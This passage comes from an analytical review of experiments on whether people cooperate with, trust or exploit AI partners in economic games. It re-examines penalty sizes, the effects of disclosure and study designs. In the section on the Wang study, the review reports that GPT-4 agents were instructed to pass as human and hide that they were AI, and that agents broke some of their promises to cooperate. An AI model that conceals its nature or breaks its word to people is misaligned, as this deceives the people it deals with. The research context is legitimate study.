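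The fall in rejections is hard to reconcile with a dislike of earning less than others. The model nearly always proposed to keep 60 points and give the participant 40, so people with that dislike should reject the offer more often when a human might receive the 60. Concern for the beneficiary explains the fall better. The estimate is uncertain, because each version had only 26 participants and the main test treated repeated decisions by the same person as independent. Still, participants' own earnings counted only half the time in the beneficiary version, which made rejection cheaper, so the payment rule's effect on their own incentives is unlikely to explain why they rejected fewer offers.

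One way to separate the motives would be to tell people that nobody receives an agent's earnings and then vary how much it cooperates. If people who understand the payoffs still match it in one-shot play, social norms are a more likely reason than guilt or a dislike of unequal earnings. The theories also differ in what they predict when the agent makes a promise or breaks one:

| Motive | Kind deed by an AI | Promise of fairness | Broken promise |
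|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of unequal earnings | People match it if they care about whoever receives the AI's earnings | Helps only by making people expect cooperation | Has the same effect as any other defection |
| Repaying intentions | People reward it if the AI seems to have had a choice | Makes later acts look more deliberate | People punish it if it looks deliberate, and largely excuse it if it looks like a fault |
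| Guilt | People match it if they think someone is counting on them | Adds guilt if it suggests that the AI expects fairness in return | People cooperate less because they expect another defection, not out of anger |
| Social norms | People match it if they think the norm covers machines, even if nobody gains | May signal that a norm of fairness applies | May suggest that the norm no longer holds |

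## Games with silent partners labelled as machines

All of these motives depend partly on what a person believes about the partner. Most of the experiments below vary that belief by labelling partners as humans or machines. The partners sent no messages, so the results mainly show whether people match an AI's actions and are only slight evidence about whether people tolerate its lapses.

### Groups in which every partner is supposedly a machine

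Makovi and colleagues ran the largest of the group experiments, with 1,988 people in the United States. Groups of four played the public goods game for 20 rounds, and each player received 20 tokens a round, worth ten cents. All the players were people, but in some groups the researchers told each player that the other three were machines, described as "computer programs that make decisions".

They also varied what players could see and do after each round. Baseline players saw only the group's total. Players in the feedback condition saw what each member had given. In the remaining conditions they saw this too, and could pay 4 tokens to give another member 12, to take 12 away, or to do whichever they preferred. The last column shows how much less people gave when they thought their partners were machines:

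| What players could see or do | People in this condition | Machine penalty in tokens out of 20 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| See the group's total | 684 | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each member's contribution | 328 | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Reward members | 328 | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Punish members | 324 | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Reward or punish members | 324 | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Without rewards or punishments, players gave about 3 tokens less, or 16% of what each had to spend, when their partners were labelled as machines. Rewards alone and punishments alone each raised giving, but players still gave less to partners labelled as machines. With both available, there was no credible difference, although the interval includes a shortfall of up to 2.3 tokens.

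The gap may have closed partly because people gave less to humans. Compared with having only one of the two tools, having both raised giving by 1.8 tokens in the supposed machine groups and lowered it by 1.0 in the human groups. The drop in the human groups could easily be due to chance, but if both estimates are right, it accounts for more than a third of the narrowing.

People also rewarded their partners less often when they thought the partners were machines. When rewards were the only tool, they used 73% of their chances to reward supposed humans and 47% of their chances to reward supposed machines. After receiving two or three rewards themselves, people with supposedly human partners kept their contributions steady, while people with supposed machines cut theirs, perhaps to see whether the rewards would continue. They did not do this when their partners could punish as well as reward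 them. Makovi and colleagues noticed the pattern only after looking at the data, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

The 3-token gap probably overstates how much any one person held back because of the label. Everyone in a supposed machine group had the same false belief, so each of them gave a little less, saw the others giving less, and matched them. Suppose the label directly lowers each person's contribution by $d$ tokens, and each person gives $s$ tokens less for every token by which the others' average falls. The gap between the two kinds of group then settles at

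$$\frac{d}{1-s}.$$

If $s$ is 0.77, the slope that approximates how the Zurich students actually played, a direct reduction of only 0.7 tokens produces a gap of 3.2 tokens. With the flatter slope of 0.425 from their contribution tables, it takes a direct reduction of 1.8. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a mild reluctance can grow in a group of people who match one another's contributions. A real program that gave steadily would not add to this decline.

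### One machine among three people

In many settings, an AI would join a group made up mostly of people. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) studied this case with 236 people recruited online. Each group had three people and a program and played ten rounds. Each player had 100 tokens per round, and the marginal per capita return was 0.375. The screen described the program as a human in half of the versions and as an AI in the others. Depending on the group, the program gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. Players saw only the group's total.

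People gave 40 to 50 tokens at first and 30 to 40 by the end, whichever label they saw. The estimated effect of the label was 0.4 tokens, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference of 5 tokens or more in either direction.

The test has two weaknesses. The researchers had not preregistered the 5-token bound, and their model treats the three people in a group as independent, although they influenced one another for ten rounds. If, for example, the average contributions of two people in the same group have a correlation of 0.3, the 90% confidence interval widens from about ±3.4 tokens to ±4.3, and the data still exclude a penalty of 5 tokens. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval widens to ±4.8, and the data no longer quite exclude that penalty.

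The program's behaviour made little difference either. Even when a program gave all 100 tokens in every round, people did not give noticeably more. This conflicts with the simple matching rule from the earlier worked example, under which people give about half their tokens alongside a fully generous AI and nothing alongside a free-riding one.

The main reason is that people responded only weakly to the group. For each extra token the others gave on average in one round, a person gave 0.14 tokens more in the next. Replacing a free-riding program with a fully generous one raises that average by 33 tokens, so each person should give about 5 tokens more in the next round. If people also respond to one another's increases and to their own habits, the long-run effect is roughly 7 tokens out of 100. With about 80 groups spread over six versions of the experiment, random variation could easily hide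 a difference of that size.

The experiment also provides weaker evidence about conditional cooperation than about average giving. The estimated slope, which measures how strongly people matched, was almost the same under both labels, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.14 to 0.11, so it extends nearly as far in each direction as the matching effect is large. If the slope with an AI-labelled member is 0.14, the slope in the other groups could be anywhere from zero to 0.25. Mutzner and colleagues showed that people gave similar amounts under both labels, but they ran no equivalence test on the slope and so could not show that people matched equally closely.

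### Why the two results differ

As a share of the endowment, the baseline penalty of Makovi and colleagues is between 12% and 20%, while Mutzner and colleagues put the effect of their label below 5%. The difference is most likely due to the number of members described as machines. Makovi and colleagues told some baseline groups that only one or two of the other members were machines. These groups gave as much as groups that believed everyone was human, so the two experiments agree where they overlap.

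A penalty that grew in proportion to the number of machines would fit the data less well. It would lower giving by 4% to 7% of the endowment when one of three partners was a machine, but the interval that Mutzner and colleagues report goes up to only 3.75%. Even one other person seems to be enough to keep people giving at the usual rate.

Fehr and Schmidt's theory of unequal earnings is consistent with this result if people compare themselves only with the humans in the group, because the threshold for full giving then stays the same when an AI replaces one human. A social norm could also explain the result, if people think they have a duty to contribute in any group that includes other people.

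Mutzner and colleagues offer another explanation: players saw only totals, so they could not tell what the AI had done. This cannot fully explain the result, because the baseline players of Makovi and colleagues also saw only totals and still gave less to supposed machines. But it may matter in mixed groups. If two humans give 50 tokens each and an AI gives nothing, a player who sees only the total might assume that all three gave about 33, while one who sees each contribution could blame the AI alone. The person in the opening example knows exactly who kept the money, so the mild response to a free-riding program in these groups is a poor guide to how that person would react.

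### Partners who might be consulting an AI

People may also cooperate less when a human partner is merely able to consult an AI. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) tested this in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, using a one-shot public goods game with 20 tokens. Nobody in their main comparison could use AI. The researchers told 81 people that the others in their group could not use it either, and 80 people that some of the others might.

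People gave 9.53 tokens on average in the first case and 7.39 in the second, which is 22% less. The paper's figure of 29% is the difference divided by the smaller average. The difference is barely significant on a one-sided test, so its size is uncertain.

The participants also filled in Fischbacher and colleagues' contribution table. The share of conditional cooperators was 73% when nobody could use AI and 80% when others might, and the share of free riders was almost the same in both cases. But when the others' average contribution rose by 10 tokens, conditional cooperators whose partners might use AI raised their own by about 1.4 tokens less than those in groups where nobody could. The classification depends only on whether a person's entries rise, not on how steeply, so the share of conditional cooperators can stay stable even when they respond less to what others give.

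Pessimism about the other members does not seem to explain the drop. Participants expected the others to give 7.28 tokens when those members might use AI and 7.79 when they could not, a difference that could be due to chance. The perceived norm changed more. When AI use was possible, participants thought others would consider 6.61 tokens an appropriate contribution, compared with 8.64 when it was not, and they felt less close to the other members.

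They had little basis for guessing what an AI would advise. When Atella-Suri and Kube put the decision to two chatbots 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing 43 times and giving everything 54 times.

### Distrust and exploitation

A person might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to take advantage of it. The distinction matters for an agent that usually keeps its word, since a good record should gradually reduce distrust but also makes the agent safer to exploit.

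In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) used nine one-shot experiments to separate the two. They recruited 1,975 people in the United States, recorded their choices, and asked most of them what they expected their partner to do.

The clearest evidence comes from a trust game. The first player can end the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then split the points evenly, at 70 each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The first player has already trusted the second by this point, so distrust is no reason to refuse an even split. The even split was chosen by 75% of people when the first player was human, but by only 34% when it was an AI.

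First players trusted humans and the AI about equally, at 74% and 78%. Trusting was in their own interest if they expected an even split, which would give them 70 points instead of 30. Cooperation with the AI dropped only where cooperating meant giving up money.

The prisoner's dilemma results are more useful for the question of conditional cooperation. In this version a person who cooperates gives up 30 points and gives the partner 70, whatever the partner does. Constant goodwill therefore cannot look like matching, as it could with the payoffs of Anwar and Georgalos. The published counts give these rates of cooperation:

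| What the person expected the partner to do | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 71% | 54% |
| Defect | 17% | 16% |
| Everyone | 49% | 36% |

People who expected the AI to cooperate were much more likely to cooperate themselves, so their behaviour towards it looks conditional. The difference between the rows is smaller with an AI (38 percentage points) than with a human (54). Some of the difference may arise because people who have already decided to cooperate assume that their partner will do the same.

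The same counts allow a rough split of the 13-point machine penalty. Slightly fewer people expected the AI to cooperate (52%) than expected a human to (59%). If only 52% had expected cooperation from a human, and people had otherwise behaved as they did, about 45% would have cooperated with humans instead of 49%. Distrust then accounts for about 4 of the 13 points, and the other 9 come almost entirely from people who expected the AI to cooperate and defected anyway. The overall gap is uncertain, since it is significant in a one-sided test but would narrowly miss significance in a two-sided one.

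If these patterns are causal, a promise would raise cooperation with the AI from 36% to 54%, and cooperation with a human from 49% to 71%, provided everyone believed it. The gap would therefore grow from 13 to 17 points. This is only an illustration, since nobody in the experiment received a promise.

Karpus and colleagues used a stag hunt to test whether people simply enjoy beating a machine. In this game, a person who defects on a cooperative partner ends up ahead of that partner but with less money than if both had cooperated. The cooperation rate was 86% with humans and 80% with the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. People gave up little or no money to finish ahead of a machine.

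In a final game, the partner first had to take a risk that could not earn them anything extra and could cost them everything. The person then chose whether to split the money evenly or keep it all, and 43% split it with a human partner, compared with 22% with an AI. Each group had only about 50 people, but the result is similar to the trust game's. People who kept the money also reported much less guilt when the partner was an AI. Bahador Bahrami, one of the researchers, said "They are fine with letting the machine down" in *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, LMU Munich's account of the study.

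The researchers told people that the AI was being developed to be sensitive to outcomes in much the way humans are, which may have led them to expect human levels of cooperation. But in follow-up experiments, people who did not read that sentence were no more pessimistic about the AI, and they still exploited it in the trust game. People also exploited it when they read that its earnings would go to the institution it represented. An institution is a vague beneficiary, however, and experiments by von Schenk and colleagues suggest that people are more generous when a particular person receives the machine's money.

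### Japan and the United States

All of the people in those nine experiments lived in the United States. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, translated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma into Japanese and had 600 people in Japan play them. They compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played the same two games earlier:

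| Decision | Americans with a human | Americans with an AI | Japanese with a human | Japanese with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player cooperates | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player splits evenly | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The Japanese participants showed no significant machine penalty. They also felt about as guilty after exploiting an AI as after exploiting a human. Their average guilt towards an AI was 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among the Americans.

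The data don't establish that exploitation of AI is absent in Japan, although the researchers describe it that way. When they combined the relevant decisions from both games, 69% of Japanese participants cooperated with humans and 61% with the AI. The experiment had only a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. There is better evidence that this gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, at least in the trust game, where it was 10 percentage points compared with 41. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

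It is not clear why the countries differ. The AI's points benefited nobody, so concern for a human beneficiary could explain the difference only if participants imagined one. The guilt scores are consistent with Japanese participants feeling a stronger obligation to the AI, but participants reported their guilt after choosing, and it may not have caused their choices. The difference could also reflect timing or recruitment, since the Americans played in 2019 and the Japanese in 2021, and the two groups came from different recruitment sites. Predictions from American samples about how people treat AI agents may not apply in other countries.

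### One round and many

Repeated play could narrow the gap in cooperation between human and machine partners, because people learn that the machine is reliable, or widen it, because they learn how far they can exploit it. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) compared one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with ones repeated for a fixed number of rounds, in a laboratory in Spain. The artificial agent acted on behalf of a human. People cooperated with the agent as much as with a human in the one-shot games, but less in the repeated games. In the repeated games, they were also more likely to defect against the agent while expecting it to cooperate.

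The one-shot result seems to contradict the American prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation fell by 13 points. The human beneficiary may explain the difference by giving people a reason to care about the agent's earnings. If so, it is surprising that the same beneficiary did not protect the agent in repeated play. Perhaps people in a longer match try defecting to see how the agent responds, and expect less trouble from a program than from an offended human. In the supposed machine groups of Makovi and colleagues, contributions fell after rewards, which looks like the same kind of testing.

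Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, also found a penalty that emerged after the first move. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with one partner. Half played with a human and half with a learning program called S++. The researchers told the truth about the partner to about half of each group and misled the rest.

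In the first round, the label had no statistically detectable effect. In the second and third rounds, people cooperated less with a supposed bot than with a supposed human, whether the partner had cooperated or defected before. The partner's own behaviour mattered more than the label. In the second round, its effect was about twice as large, with regression coefficients of 0.98 for behaviour and 0.47 for the label.

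This is one of the few results here that bear on tolerance, because it includes people whose partner had just defected. They were less willing to cooperate again if they thought the partner was a bot. But so were people whose partner had just cooperated, and the regression estimates a single effect of the bot label for both groups. People may therefore have been less cooperative towards bots in general, without being any less forgiving.

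### What disclosure costs

The program S++ rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes long runs of defection. People who played with it cooperated in 46% of rounds, compared with 41% for people who played with a human. Most of the difference came from later rounds, when cooperation between humans declined but cooperation with the program held steady.

The advantage depended on people not knowing they were playing with a bot. Telling them lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points, enough to make S++ no better than a human partner whom people knew to be human. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling another 190 people, before the game, that players do better if they treat the bot like a human. These people behaved essentially the same as those who had not received the advice.

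Part of that loss may come from how the program reacts to defection, and not only from how people feel about bots. When a partner defects, S++ lowers its estimate of what it can earn with that partner, and as the estimate falls, it tries for mutual cooperation less often. The estimate fell further when people knew they were playing with a bot. An agent whose cooperation did not depend on past earnings would avoid this feedback, but people could exploit it more easily.

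*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT rather than a specialised game-playing algorithm like S++. ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of one of two human players. Across 3,552 people and several two-player games, fairness, trust, trustworthiness, cooperation and coordination all fell when ChatGPT took over the partner's decision, even though a real person was still affected by the outcome.

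Dvorak and colleagues found no such reaction when people were unsure whether their partner or ChatGPT had made the decision. People also struggled to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. Players who could delegate to ChatGPT often did, particularly when the other player would not find out.

The way the researchers asked the question may have enlarged the effect of disclosure. In one version with disclosure in the preprint *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), the other player made two decisions, one in case the partner decided personally and one in case the partner delegated, while in the version without disclosure the player made only one. Someone who makes both decisions may feel that they ought to differ. A fairer comparison would have each person face only one of the two cases.

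The finding that uncertainty does no harm is also hard to reconcile with the experiment in Bonn, where just knowing that others might consult AI lowered contributions. The games differ, however, and in Bonn the people who might use AI still made the final decision. The comparison groups differ too. The Bonn instructions assured one group that nobody could use AI, which may have raised that group's contributions above their usual level.

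### False labels and scripted partners

Several of these experiments depend on deceiving participants. Deception lets researchers vary only the partner's label at the start, so nobody can mistake the effect of a program's clumsy play for a machine penalty.

The drawback of this design is that some people do not believe the label. In Mutzner and colleagues' experiment, 18.6% of participants said afterwards that they had doubted the description of their group. If a fifth of people ignore a label, a true penalty of 4 tokens appears as an average of about 3.2. Doubt therefore tends to make a penalty look smaller, which is a bigger problem for studies that find none. When Mutzner and colleagues excluded the doubters, the estimate from their main regression rose from 1.1 tokens to 3.1 but was still not statistically significant. They did not report an equivalence test for this smaller group.

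Makovi and colleagues also mention that people who take part in many online studies may come to expect deception and assume that supposedly human partners are machines. Both groups in an experiment would then have similar beliefs about their partners, which would again hide part of the penalty.

Karpus and colleagues avoided deception by having their AI choose at random, with the same probability of cooperating as the people in the human version of the game. This works well for a single round. In a longer match, such a partner's choices would not depend on what the person did, and people would soon notice that it never rewarded or punished them.

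Scripting a partner also lets researchers vary what the AI does, which they cannot do when the partner is a human falsely labelled as an AI. But the scripts in these experiments were extreme or simple. The programs used by Mutzner and colleagues gave everything, gave nothing or copied the group, and none cooperated nine times in ten. A test of tolerance would need a partner that usually cooperates and sometimes defects, and people would have to see each defection and know that this partner made it. It would also need a second version with the same moves but a partner labelled as human, because Fudenberg and colleagues found that many people overlook a first defection by a human too.

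## The experiment with fair agents that sometimes broke promises

None of the machine partners in those experiments made promises. Wang and colleagues tested AI partners that promised to cooperate and usually did, but sometimes broke their word. The final version of their paper, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, appeared in *National Science Review* in April 2026 (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026). Its main figures match those of the preprint, but its causal claims are weaker.

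### The design

The participants were 1,152 students in three Chinese cities, divided into eight groups of 144. Each student played ten one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner every time. If both players cooperated, each earned 70 points, and if both defected, each earned 40. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10. A point was worth 0.06 yuan, so defecting on a cooperative partner gained a student 0.6 yuan and cost the partner 3.6 yuan.

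Before each choice, both players wrote two short messages in their own words. After each round, they saw what both players had chosen and earned. The students also played ten rounds without messages as part of a larger study. Half of them played these rounds first, so they had some practice before the rounds with messages.

The agents ran on GPT-4, and the three types differed only in a short description of their character:

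- The cooperative agent's instructions were to maximise both players' earnings and to care about the partner's feelings.
- The selfish agent's instructions were to maximise its own earnings and ignore the partner's.
- The fair agent's instructions were to maximise its own earnings but also to value fairness and the partner's earnings and feelings, while putting its own somewhat ahead.

The researchers instructed every agent to work out an ideal pair of moves and write a message persuading its partner to go along with it, but they did not instruct any agent to make or break a promise. They also told the agents to write like a human and not to reveal that they were AI assistants. This did not mislead the students in four of the groups, because the researchers had told those students whether their partners were "humans" or "intelligent machines". In the other four groups, students knew only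 that their partners might be either.

### What people and agents did

The promises hardly differed between the three types. An early preprint, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), reports that at least 99% of the agents' messages declared an intention to cooperate, whatever the agent's character, compared with 83% of the humans' messages. What the agents did next differed a great deal. The following results are for students who knew what their partners were:

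| Partner | Pairs that agreed to cooperate | Agreements the student broke | Agreements the partner broke | Student cooperation compared with human partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 75.5% | 45.2% | 45.2% | |
| Fair agent | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% | 3.8 points lower |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0.0% | 16.9 points lower |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% | 26.5 points lower |

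Students cooperated almost as often with fair agents as with humans, and the difference of 0.11 standard deviations was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). They cooperated less with cooperative agents (0.52 standard deviations lower than with humans) and least with selfish agents (0.97 lower).

Students cooperated more with fair agents than with selfish ones, which fits the idea that people match their partners' behavior. But they cooperated less with agents that always cooperated than with fair agents, which contradicts that idea. A contribution rule of the kind fitted to public goods games predicts the opposite, because under such a rule any defection by a partner lowers cooperation.

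Students reached agreements with fair agents more often than with humans, but also broke them more often. Multiplying the share of rounds with an agreement by the share of agreements that students kept gives a rough estimate of how often they agreed to cooperate and then did so. This was about 41% of rounds with humans, 38% with fair agents, 26% with cooperative agents and 17% with selfish agents.

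The published agreement rate for human pairs, 75.5%, looks wrong because the significance tests reported beside it imply about 80%. Fair agents did better than humans with either figure.

### Fair agents were more reliable than people

Fair agents broke about one agreement in ten, while students playing one another broke nearly one in two. By this measure, they were much closer to the cooperative agents than to humans, although Wang and colleagues describe the fair agents as imperfect in much the way that people are.

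Makovi and colleagues held the partners' behaviour constant and changed only the label. In this experiment, the machines behaved much better than the humans but got no more cooperation. A machine that broke 45% of its agreements would probably have got less cooperation than humans who did the same, so the fair agents may have overcome the machine penalty only by behaving better than the humans.

This may not matter to a designer who only wants people to cooperate with an agent, but it matters for predicting how people treat a machine and a person with the same record.

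### How large a penalty the data allow

Wang and colleagues report no equivalence test, but their published figures allow a rough one. The gap of 3.8 points has a standard error of about 3.6 points, which gives a 90% interval from 2 points more cooperation with fair agents to 10 points less. The test would not show equivalence within 5 points and would barely show it within 10.

That rules out a penalty as large as the 13 points that Karpus and colleagues found in their American prisoner's dilemma, but not a penalty half that size. The interval should probably be somewhat wider, because the calculation treats students as independent, but those with human partners influenced one another's choices over the ten rounds.

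A more serious problem is that the researchers did not assign students to the different partners at random. They ran each condition in a single city over one or two days:

| Partner | City when students knew the partner's type | Cooperation compared with human partners | City when students did not know | Cooperation compared with human partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Kunming | | Xi'an | |
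| Fair agent | Xi'an | 3.8 points lower | Xi'an | 2.2 points lower |
| Cooperative agent | Kunming | 16.9 points lower | Taiyuan | 6.3 points lower |
| Selfish agent | Kunming | 26.5 points lower | Taiyuan | 12.5 points lower |

Among students who knew their partner's type, all those who met fair agents were in Xi'an and all the others were in Kunming. If students in Xi'an are more cooperative, this would make fair agents look better than they are. Differences between places can be large, as they were between Harvard and Nottingham in the human experiments with noisy moves. The students also differed in age and gender. In one of the two sessions with disclosed fair agents, the average age was 25 and 78% were women, while the other disclosed sessions had average ages between 19 and 23 and between 46% and 64% women.

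The comparison between fair agents and humans is better controlled where students did not know their partner's type, because both groups played in Xi'an on consecutive days. The gap there was only 2.2 points, which supports the finding that fair agents can do about as well as humans. However, this comparison cannot show how people treat an agent they know is a machine.

The advantage of fair agents over cooperative ones is less certain. When students did not know the partner's type, fair agents got only 4.1 points more cooperation than cooperative agents, with an interval from 5.6 points less to 13.8 points more. Fair agents broke 12.6% of their agreements there and cooperative agents broke 0.2%, so the difference in reliability was at least as large as before. People may take advantage of a partner that always cooperates mainly when they know it is a machine, but comparing the two settings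 cannot establish this because the cities also differed.

### The curve relating broken promises to cooperation

Wang and colleagues also fitted a curve to the 432 students who knew they were playing with agents. It relates each student's cooperation rate to the share of promises that the student's partners broke. If $x$ is that share and $p$ is the probability that the student cooperates, the fitted curve is

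$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = c + 2.87x - 9.65x^2 + 5.96x^3 ,$$

where $c$ sets the level of cooperation with agents that never break a promise.

The researchers do not name the scale of the equation's left-hand side, so reading it as log-odds is an inference. The coefficients make little sense on a plain percentage scale. At a breach rate of 90%, the three terms add up to −0.89, which would put cooperation 89 percentage points below its level with perfectly reliable agents. Students cooperated with those agents far less than 89% of the time, so the resulting cooperation rate would be negative. On the log-odds scale, the curve comes close to the low cooperation that selfish agents received.

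The curve peaks where its slope is zero:

$$2.87 - 19.3x + 17.88x^2 = 0 .$$

The solutions are $x \approx 0.18$, where cooperation is highest, and $x \approx 0.90$, where it is lowest. At the peak, the log-odds are 0.24 above their starting point. The change in percentage points depends on the starting level, so the next table shows it for 50%, chosen for convenience, and for 26%, which is about how often students cooperated after an agreement with agents that never broke one.

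| Promises the agents broke | Change in log-odds | Cooperation if it starts at 50% | Cooperation if it starts at 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50% | 26% |
| 10% | +0.20 | 55% | 30% |
| 18% | +0.24 | 56% | 31% |
| 39% | 0 | 50% | 26% |
| 50% | −0.23 | 44% | 22% |
| 90% | −0.89 | 29% | 13% |

The predicted benefit of occasional breaches is therefore at most 5 or 6 percentage points, much less than the gap between the fair and cooperative agents. Students agreed and then cooperated in 38% of rounds with fair agents, 12 points more than with cooperative ones. A breach rate of about 10% accounts for only 4 of those points, so something else about the fair agents, or about the students who met them, must explain the rest.

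The exact position of the peak is unreliable because few students could have experienced that rate of broken promises. An average student reached eight or nine agreements with fair agents, so one broken promise was a rate of about 11% and two were about 23%. The peak falls between these rates.

The peak also moves when students do not know their partner's type. For those students, Wang and colleagues fitted a curve with an extra term, and it peaks at a breach rate near 11% with a gain of only 0.16. The curve rises slightly again between breach rates of about 57% and 75%. People are unlikely to prefer agents that break three quarters of their promises to agents that break somewhat more than half, so this second rise more likely comes from the shape of the formula. The small rise near zero could have the same origin.

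The evidence for the initial rise is also weaker than it looks. The rise has a coefficient of 2.87 with a standard error of 1.28, which makes it just significant. But the researchers seem to have calculated that error as if each student's ten choices were independent, although some people cooperate most of the time and others hardly ever do. In their other regression on the same students, the unexplained variation is about 3.3 times what independent choices would produce. If the same is true of the curve, the standard error should be about 1.8 times as large, and the initial rise would no longer be significant. The fall in cooperation at high breach rates is much larger, and the low cooperation with selfish agents is separate evidence for it.

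### Whether the broken promises caused the cooperation

Even a reliable curve would not show that breaking a promise makes people more cooperative, because the researchers assigned the agents' characters but let the agents choose when to defect. In the journal version, Wang and colleagues say that their findings are correlational.

Combining the three types of agent could produce the initial rise by itself. Suppose broken promises have no effect, and students cooperate in 38% of rounds with fair agents and 26% with cooperative ones for other reasons, perhaps because of how the agents write or because the students live in different cities. At a breach rate of 9.6%, about 60 of the 144 students with fair agents would never see a broken promise. The curve's zero point combines these students with all 144 who had cooperative agents, giving an average cooperation rate of about 30%. Nearly everyone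 with a low but positive breach rate had fair agents, so the rate there is 38%.

Cooperation therefore seems to rise by 8 points when agents start breaking promises, even though the calculation assumes that the promises make no difference. On the log-odds scale, this rise is 0.38, more than the 0.24 in the published curve. The calculation is illustrative, but it shows that the curve gives no reason to attribute the rise in cooperation to the broken promises themselves.

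Other biases work in the opposite direction and would make broken promises look more harmful than they are. Before choosing, an agent reread the messages and considered whether to trust its partner, so a student who wrote evasively and planned to defect was probably more likely to meet a defection. The agents also received the results of their own earlier rounds, so an agent that several students had cheated may have become more wary. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out the others.

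Another difficulty is that each student's breach rate and cooperation rate cover all ten rounds, so a promise broken in the last round counts as much as one broken in the first, even though it came too late to affect any choice. A better analysis would include only students with fair agents and test whether they cooperated more or less after seeing a broken promise. The data are public, so others could try this.

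A new experiment could randomise the breaches. All students would meet the same agent with the same messages, but for some, the experimenters would replace one in ten of the agent's cooperative moves with a defection. If the true gain is the 4 points that the curve predicts and students vary as much as they did here, a reliable test would need about 900 people per group instead of 144.

Even that would not show whether people forgive an agent if no student met the same partner twice, as in this experiment. Anwar and Georgalos come closer to testing forgiveness by pairing each person with the same talking agent for a whole match.

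### Why the most reliable agents got less cooperation

Wang and colleagues propose that strong reciprocity explains the difference between fair and cooperative agents, if that difference is real. Strong reciprocity is a willingness to cooperate even when it leaves one worse off, combined with a readiness to stop when others do not cooperate. The researchers think people recognise this pattern in the fair agents and respond as they would to another person.

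Research experts read the reasoning that the agents wrote before each choice. They judged that when fair agents broke promises, they mostly did so to avoid a risk or an unequal result. The experts saw little sign that fair agents were trying to exploit a trusting partner. Selfish agents mostly defected regardless of what they expected the partner to do.

But students never saw this reasoning. To recognise a fair agent as a conditional cooperator, they would have had to notice that it defected mainly when it expected them to defect. They had very little evidence of this, because each student saw only about one broken promise, every time from a different agent. The theory also has to explain why people would think agents that broke 10% of their agreements behaved like human partners, who broke 45%.

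The preprint attributes the result to strong reciprocity. The journal version calls this explanation a hypothesis and says the experiment cannot distinguish strong reciprocity from weak reciprocity, in which people cooperate because they expect to benefit. It suggests asking participants in each round what they expect their partner to do.

Wang and colleagues also argue that fair agents established cooperation as a social norm. After the ten rounds, students guessed how often other participants in their condition had cooperated, and earned 10 yuan for a correct answer. Students with fair agents guessed highest, 0.65 standard deviations above students with human partners. Yet cooperation with fair agents was, if anything, slightly lower than with humans, so students with fair agents overestimated cooperation relative to those with human partners.

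This could be because students with human partners had watched ten other participants play, many of whom defected, while students with agents had seen no other participant's choices. The students with agents may have based their guess on their own behaviour or on the agents' good conduct. Across all the agents, students who expected more cooperation from others cooperated more themselves. But they guessed after playing, so their own choices may have shaped their guesses.

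Another possibility is that an agent that never defects seems stupid. Students rated their partners on several traits, from −3 to 3:

| Partner | Trustworthy | Fair | Intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fair agent | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Cooperative agent | 2.4 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Selfish agent | −1.4 | −1.0 | 0.6 |

Students rated cooperative agents highest for trustworthiness and fairness but lowest for intelligence. Among students paired with agents, those who rated their partners as more intelligent cooperated more, while ratings of trustworthiness were almost unrelated to cooperation once the researchers controlled for the other ratings.

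However, broken promises correlated only weakly with perceived intelligence (0.11). The selfish agents were also rated as intelligent, yet students cooperated with them least, so seeming intelligent is not enough to win cooperation. People who had taken advantage of an agent for ten rounds may also have called it unintelligent afterwards to justify doing so.

The trust ratings are evidence that fear of being cheated doesn't fully explain why students defected. If it did, they should have cooperated most with the cooperative agents, which they trusted most and which never cheated them. Fear could still explain why they cooperated so little with selfish agents, since someone who cooperates with a defector earns 10 points instead of 40.

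Fear might work in another way if students thought a fair agent could detect a dishonest message and defect in response. They might then try to sound sincere to win its cooperation, and find it harder to defect afterwards. But a convincing lie would still earn the most, and students broke more than half of their agreements with fair agents.

Exploitation more easily explains how students treated the cooperative agents. Students could be almost certain that the agent would cooperate, and many took the extra 10 points, leaving the agent worse off. Karpus and colleagues found the same behavior with silent machines, and Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found it in repeated games. Wang and colleagues also report in their early preprint that people often exploited the cooperative agents' altruism. Students seem to have disagreed about what was normal, since their guesses about others clustered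 around both exploiting the cooperative agents and repaying them.

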